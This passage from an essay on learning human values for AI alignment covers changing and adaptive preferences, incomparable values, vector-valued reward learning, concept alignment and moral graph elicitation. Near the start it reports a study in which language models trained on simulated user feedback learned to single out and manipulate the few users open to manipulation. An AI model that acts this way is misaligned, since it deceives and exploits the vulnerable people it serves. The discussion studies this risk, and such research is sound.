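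Judging by a person's initial preferences can also go badly wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, it will keep him that way even if he starts to have doubts.

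A single utility function can include θ in the state, as with other kinds of context, but Carroll and colleagues argue that someone still has to decide which Bob scores each step. The most natural reading is that the current Bob does, but that is the real-time notion, under which the system converts him. They also prove that once someone has chosen a notion of alignment, an ordinary reward function can represent it if the state includes the whole history. A utility function can therefore represent any of the answers in the table, but this is no reason to prefer one of them.

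They argue that this choice is already implicit in existing methods. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to the real-time notion, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard RLHF resembles the final notion, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

More recent experiments suggest that the danger is real. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and co-authors (2025), describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors (2025), reports experiments on political issues with nearly 77,000 people.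 Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. This shows that chatbots can influence people, but not that they change people's values, because someone can change her mind about a policy without changing what she values.

Carroll and colleagues point out that their formalism cannot directly express what people want their future preferences to be. Clara may ask a teacher to make her care about intonation, and Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she wants to become someone who likes exercise. These wishes would help distinguish Diana from Bob.

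So would the test that Clara passed. If Diana always wanted to be healthy, she can use her earlier standards to explain why the nudges were good for her. Bob will say that he always cared about the truth and has now found it. To reject his explanation, someone has to judge the evidence for the conspiracy, and the reward functions don't contain that evidence.

### Learning to accept deprivation

People's preferences can also adapt to having too little, without any machine influencing them. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen describes a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were a particularly deprived group, but fewer than 3% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India.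 The women there did the heaviest work for less pay than the men and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma saw this as the way things were, so she didn't complain.

Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. A learner that took Jayamma's choices and answers at face value would conclude that equal pay mattered little to her. A machine that deferred to her tradition would do no better, since she had learned from it what to expect. The cautious notions of alignment don't help either, since several of them use what would happen without the machine as their baseline, and without it she would have gone on expecting less than the men.

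Stigler and Becker's theory has an unexpected advantage here, because it can explain Jayamma's silence without assuming that she cares less about good pay than the men do. If tastes are much the same in everyone, she stays silent because complaining would make her worse off. This explanation may be true of some women in her position, but it can't explain why someone would sincerely report good health when she is ill.

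MacIntyre would reply that a tradition can provide the means to criticise what it teaches. In his Church Life Journal essay, he says that practical experience lets Aristotelians identify which of Aristotle's ideas came from the prejudices of Athenian and Macedonian elites, and reject them. He also lists four sets of goods that everyone needs in order to flourish:

- adequate food, clothing, shelter, exercise, education and opportunity to work
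- affection, good teaching and criticism from family, friends and colleagues
- institutions that provide security and stability
- the powers of reasoning, self-knowledge and communication that an independent person needs

A life that seriously lacks any of these is worse, even if the person living it has come to accept the lack. This gives MacIntyre a standard for condemning a custom that leaves women hungry or uneducated.

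Liberals doubt that he is entitled to this standard. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books asks how someone can value traditional thought and still say, as Aristotle did, "This custom is barbaric". If the same tradition teaches people both a custom and how to reason, their reasoning may favour the custom. The woman who sincerely prefers that only men speak at village meetings is in this position, and because she stays silent, the men never hear an objection from her.

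Nussbaum's alternative is a list of capabilities that every person is entitled to, including bodily health, education and a say in politics, whatever her tradition teaches. She need not use them all, so a woman who is able to speak at a meeting may still choose to stay quiet. The list overlaps a good deal with MacIntyre's four sets of goods. Nussbaum and MacIntyre disagree mainly about who decides what place each good should have in a life. Nussbaum leaves this largely to the individual, whereas MacIntyre thinks we can decide it well only with others whom we trust and who will criticise us.

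Alasdair MacIntyre adds that people can reason together in this way only if they don't have to fear force or fraud. By that standard, men who keep women silent through fear also damage their own reasoning, and a member of the village could make this criticism. But Kenneth McIntyre argues in *Practical Reason and Teleology* that Alasdair MacIntyre never adequately answers the challenge of modern pluralism, in which people disagree about what human life is for. Two people can accept all four sets of goods and still disagree about whether a daughter should leave home to study.

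A designer who wants to correct for adaptive preferences could ask what people would want if they were better informed, or check their preferences against a list like these. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water and a health visitor. Their endorsing the change afterwards isn't enough to justify it, since Bob endorses his too, but anyone can check whether clean water makes people in the village ill less often.

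## Thick values, reasons and options that cannot be ranked

When the women in Andhra Pradesh came to see their living conditions as unhealthy, they were applying a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call conditions unhealthy is to say that they make people ill and are bad for that reason. Honesty, courage and cruelty are also thick concepts. "Better" is a thin one, because learning that A is better than B reveals almost nothing else about either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference is just as thin, since it is only an ordering of two options.

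Suppose Priya tells a colleague that his talk was dull, when she could have praised it. She may value honesty, want him to do better next time, or dislike him. Each motive would lead her to prefer criticism to praise, so a learner that records only that preference can't predict her answer if he asks about a talk he will never give again. She would still have a reason to criticise that talk if she values honesty, but not if she only wanted to help him improve.

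A defender of utility functions can give the learner features such as "honest" and "helpful" and fit a weight to each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a good start but doubt that these thick concepts are features in the same sense as miles of motorway. To judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. Judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with what is already known in the field. Language models may be able to make such judgements approximately, since they have learned how people use the words.

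Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a weighted sum implies that people can trade any value for any other at some rate, which is the scalar claim.

### A job abroad and £500 more

Values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different goods in different ways. For instance, they love their friends and respect strangers, but merely use a hammer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between risking severe poverty in a democratic country and living securely in a country without political freedom.

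Different units don't refute the scalar claim, since shoppers trade a printer's speed against its price. The claim fails only if a person cannot rank some pair of options, even as equal. Philosophers, including Ruth Chang, have tried to establish this with the small-improvement argument. We can apply it to the woman who cannot compare a career abroad with living near her parents:

1. She doesn't prefer the job abroad to staying, or staying to the job.
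2. If she were indifferent between them, any improvement to the job would make her prefer it to staying.
3. The employer adds £500 to the salary. She prefers the better-paid job to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to staying.
4. So she was not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

No utility function can represent these preferences. She considers neither the job nor staying better, so the function must give them equal numbers, u(job) = u(stay). She prefers the job with a £500 raise to the job without it, so u(job + £500) > u(job). Together these imply u(job + £500) > u(stay), but she does not prefer the job with the raise to staying.

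Chang argues that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, rather than incomparable. A utility function can't represent parity or incomparability, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

A defender can argue that such preferences are irrational because they expose the person who holds them to loss. She might swap the better-paid job for staying, then swap staying for the original job, since she has no preference against either swap. Like the stamp collector, she ends up worse off, in this case by £500. She can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. But then what she accepts depends on what she has given up, so her choices are no longer independent of context.

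A machine that acts for her needs to know whether she is indifferent or has a gap in her preferences. It can accept the job as soon as the salary rises if she is indifferent, but it should probably ask her if she has a gap. Language models may be bad at noticing such gaps. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models allocating scarce resources could match people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones. Earlier research it reviews finds models more decisive than people in moral dilemmas.

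### Indifference, uncertainty or a gap

Defenders have two other explanations of why £500 makes no difference to her. One is that people are indifferent between options whose values differ by less than some margin. As Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956, nobody can taste a single extra grain of sugar in coffee, so a drinker may be indifferent at every step from no sugar to five spoonfuls and still prefer one end to the other. But the woman easily notices £500 when she compares two otherwise identical jobs, so defenders have to add that the margin is wider when options are less alike. This is plausible, but it means that one number per option isn't enough, because the margin depends on which two options are being compared.

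The other explanation is that she has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, the difference in value between the job and staying is equally likely to favour either, with a standard deviation of £20,000. An extra £500 then raises the chance that the job is better only from 50% to 51%, so it is unsurprising that she remains undecided. But if she maximised expected utility, she would now choose the job, because it would be worth £500 more than staying on average. A defender of this explanation therefore has to say that she is also unsure of the average.

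Chang replies with cases where a person seems to have all the relevant information. Someone who has just tasted coffee and tea may find neither better, and may still find neither better when the tea is replaced with a slightly more fragrant one. A defender can answer that people are sometimes unsure even about their own tastes.

Records of forced choices can't settle whether the woman's ranking has a gap. If she had to choose many times, she might pick the better-paid job over staying 51% of the time and over the original job every time. The commuter with two nearly identical buses produced the same pattern, and a random-utility model explains it without a gap, provided that both versions of the job always get the same random change in utility.

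Experimenters therefore have to allow some other response, such as "I can't rank these" or leaving the choice to a coin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. An indifferent person might also use the coin, but she should stop once one option gets slightly better, whereas someone with incomplete preferences may continue. Someone who is merely uncertain should be willing to pay for information, such as a trial month abroad. If she still can't rank the options after learning everything she wanted to know, the case that her preferences are incomplete is much stronger.

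### Keeping values apart before combining them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages, called Evaluate, Commensurate and Decide. In the woman's case, the first stage scores each option separately on each value. One option might score 9 for her career and 3 for her family, and the other 4 for her career and 8 for her family. The second stage combines these scores if she has a way to do so in that context, and otherwise leaves the options unranked. The third picks an action using whatever ranking is available.

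The model includes ordinary utility functions as the special case in which the second stage always succeeds. It also keeps the separate scores, which record part of the reason for a choice. But a learner must infer three stages from the same behaviour, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may provide too little information about the concepts behind them.

They list several ways to represent preferences with gaps. One gives each option an interval of utilities and ranks A above B only if A's whole interval lies above B's. Suppose the job has the interval 40 to 60, staying has 45 to 55, and £500 adds 1 to both ends of the job's interval. The job and staying overlap before and after the raise, as they should. But the better-paid job (41 to 61) also overlaps with the original one, so this rule implies that she doesn't care about the £500. A vector of scores, one for her career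 and one for her family, avoids the problem. The raise might change the job from (9, 3) to (9.1, 3), which improves one score without lowering the other, while staying, at (4, 8), is still better for her family and worse for her career.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) also starts from vectors. It splits the task into learning what each value means in a given setting, which it assumes everyone agrees on, and learning how much weight each person gives it. In its example, a traveller chooses between a short route through the city and a longer one on the motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4,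 so she takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency, the value she cares about more.

They tested the method on simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences, and on simulated drivers who crossed part of Shanghai's road network while weighing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learner first trained on 10,000 pairs of trajectories for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers, each with a number for how much better one trajectory was than the other on a given value. It then estimated each agent's weights on these values from the agent's behaviour. For the firefighters, it recovered the weights almost exactly and ranked over 99% of new pairs correctly. The table gives some of the results for drivers, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

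| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The learned weights produced the same routes as the true weights in every case. But they included a weight of 0.15 on sustainability for a driver who did not care about it, because faster roads also use less fuel. A city that used such weights to estimate how much its drivers care about the environment could be badly wrong, even if the weights predicted their routes perfectly.

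The simulated agents maximised a weighted sum, so the high scores don't show that people do. Multiplying the vector by the weights also produces a single reward function, which restores the scalar claim. The vector could represent a gap in the ranking if the learner estimated a range of weights instead. With weights that add up to 1, the city route ranks higher only if efficiency has a weight above 0.73. A traveller who considers any weight from 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable therefore has no ranking of the two routes, and making the city route one minute quicker might not give her one.

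### Inferring one value from another

People can often infer what someone would value in a new case from the person's other values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. A scorpion would threaten the cousin's health, which he almost certainly values.

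De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that it affects. The impact is the expected value of x if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth −8 − (−20) = 12 to her, even if it is worth nothing in itself. If she learned that she was immune, it would be worth 0. A learner that had simply given "vaccinated" a reward of 12 would go on booking appointments for her.

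De Font-Reaulx argues that utility functions hide this structure, since they record that Miriam values being vaccinated but not that she values it because of the flu. A defender can reply that standard decision theory already separates the vaccination from the reason for it, by assigning utilities to outcomes and using probabilities to link actions to outcomes. The error comes from attaching the reward to the wrong event, and the results on reward shaping showed that behaviour in one setting may not reveal which event the reward belongs to. The learner also needs to know what Miriam believes about vaccines.

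His proposal keeps the single scale, and he argues for it but doesn't test it. It works well for values that are means to something else. It works less well if Priya cares about honesty, because telling her colleague the truth is itself honest and doesn't cause honesty later. A learner has to understand the concept of honesty to know what else would be honest.

### How people frame the task

A learner can also infer the wrong preferences when its model includes options that the person doesn't know are available. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe Alice, who would rather buy coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't realise the building is unlocked. When she walks to the restaurant instead, standard IRL infers that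 she prefers the restaurant.

They turned this story into grid mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid-looking blocks, some of which had gaps a walker could pass through. One learner inferred only the walker's reward, while a joint learner also inferred whether she knew about the gaps. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't know about the gaps, so she reached pink in only one of three mazes. The reward-only learner inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

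The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred that she preferred pink, and in the other three, 98% or 99% were right. People's judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and 0.757 with the other learner's, though each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that walkers might not notice the gaps and would always go to their favourite colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they are given it, but doesn't show whether they would think of it themselves.

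Alice lacks a fact, but she has an ordinary reward function throughout. The experiment supports modelling what people notice, but it doesn't test the scalar claim. Rane and colleagues' own examples are similar. A family that doesn't apply for financial support may not know it is eligible, so a machine shouldn't conclude that the family doesn't want the money.

### Informed preferences and thick models of value

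Cases like Alice's suggest that a machine should serve informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. De Font-Reaulx raises the question with the example of a man who smokes only because he believes that cigarettes barely affect his health. Many defenders of preferences would act on his informed preference, which is to quit.

Edelman and colleagues object that the theory of preference doesn't settle what counts as full information. The smoker could read the statistics, or he could spend a week on a cancer ward. The ward might put him off cigarettes by informing him or merely by upsetting him, and someone has to decide which. They add that such corrections can only remove distorted preferences. A man can discover that he doesn't really want to scroll through his phone all evening without discovering what he wants to do instead.

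They propose "thick models of value", which take a position on what a value is without settling which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. They describe four kinds of restriction:

- Values must have a certain content or format. For example, a designer might admit only criteria that are part of living well, and leave out mere means such as acquiring wealth.
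- Values and norms must be connected to real situations and practices, so that a rule counts as a norm only if some community accepts it.
- Values must pass a basic test of fitness. Honesty remains useful to many people in many situations, unlike a passing fad.
- A new value must improve on an old one, by correcting an omission or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should take priority. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect for the listener.

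The test of improvement resembles MacIntyre's account of how one tradition defeats another. A model could also use it to classify the rejection of slavery as progress, whereas a record of preferences shows only that they changed.

The restrictions are less neutral than a grammar. A miser who loves money for its own sake could not use the format to express what he cares about most. He may be mistaken about what is worth wanting, but the designer has settled that question before asking him. Edelman and colleagues would say that a designer who uses informed preferences makes such decisions too, and that it is better to make them openly. In a table comparing their approach with others, they concede that thick models are "Still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations.

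### The moral graph

The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They tried it on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three people: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

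A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone began with "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices in their own life and what had mattered to them in making those choices. It turned the answers into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. People who value honesty can end up with different cards. One person may attend to the strength of the evidence, another to how listeners might misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself. 97% of participants arrived at a card.

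To compare the values, participants read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most participants said yes, the researchers linked the two values for that context. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages, which gives a value more credit for being judged wiser than one that was itself judged wiser than others.

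The process took a typical participant 15 minutes, and 89.1% felt that it represented them well. When participants saw their own value next to its neighbours in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. The ranking also seemed to reflect participants' experience. Among those who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

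These figures show that people liked the process, which is some evidence that it is legitimate but not that it found the wisest values. The researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The graph contained only one small cycle, but this may reflect consistency in GPT-4's judgments of which value is wiser as much as agreement among Americans. A stronger test would give half the participants a story in which the change runs in the opposite direction.

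Participants also judged whether other people's values applied to the question they had chosen. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could equally mean that the cards are so vague that they fit a question about abortion as well as one about homework.

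The researchers didn't train a model on the graph in this study. They also note that the best value for a person in a position such as therapist may not suit a machine in the same position, which is a reason to consider the standards of the machine's role as well.

### Values written as text

AI companies mostly write values down in plain language. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text", and their examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitutional approach. They imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" is too vague to determine which it should do, and adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Principles contributed by the public can be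 as empty as "The AI should be fun".

This is a fair criticism of a short list of principles, but current documents have more structure. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. Anthropic's constitution explains many of the reasons behind its rules. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation, and these documents have become somewhat more like law. But ranking instructions by authority still doesn't settle what would help the student.

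Like a written principle, a values card is text that a language model has to interpret. The cards differ from principles in degree, since they are more specific than most principles and come with a context. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parent whose child doesn't want to take Ritalin. GPT-4 with values cards drew on detailed guidance for each reply, while Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, picked general principles such as avoiding the appearance of medical authority. This example doesn't test the difference, because it covers only one conversation and compares two different models.

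### Whether endorsement brings preferences back

Moral graph elicitation depends on people saying which of two values is wiser. This looks like another preference between options, which thick models are supposed to replace. Klingefjord and colleagues answer that one value is wiser than another for a person in some context if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. She could be wrong about this and others could dispute it, as with a wine judge's verdict but not a preference for tea.

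Training a model reintroduces preferences. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest having annotators rate how well each reply follows the highest-ranked value, or training a reward model on pairs of replies in which the one based on the wiser value counts as better. Either method trains the chatbot to maximise a reward function. PageRank also gives every value a number, so within a context the graph comes close to satisfying the scalar claim. The exceptions are conflicts that no third value resolves, about 4% of cases, which the researchers leave unranked. The graph departs further from the context claim, since its links hold only in particular contexts.

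Endorsement also has the weakness it had in Bob's case. As a conspiracy theorist, he could make his change sound like a gain in wisdom. His values card might list "signs that the official account is hiding something". Other participants can vote against him, which is more protection than a record of his own preferences would give. But if most of them had spent the year reading the same theories, they would vote with him, and the graph would rank his new value above the old one.
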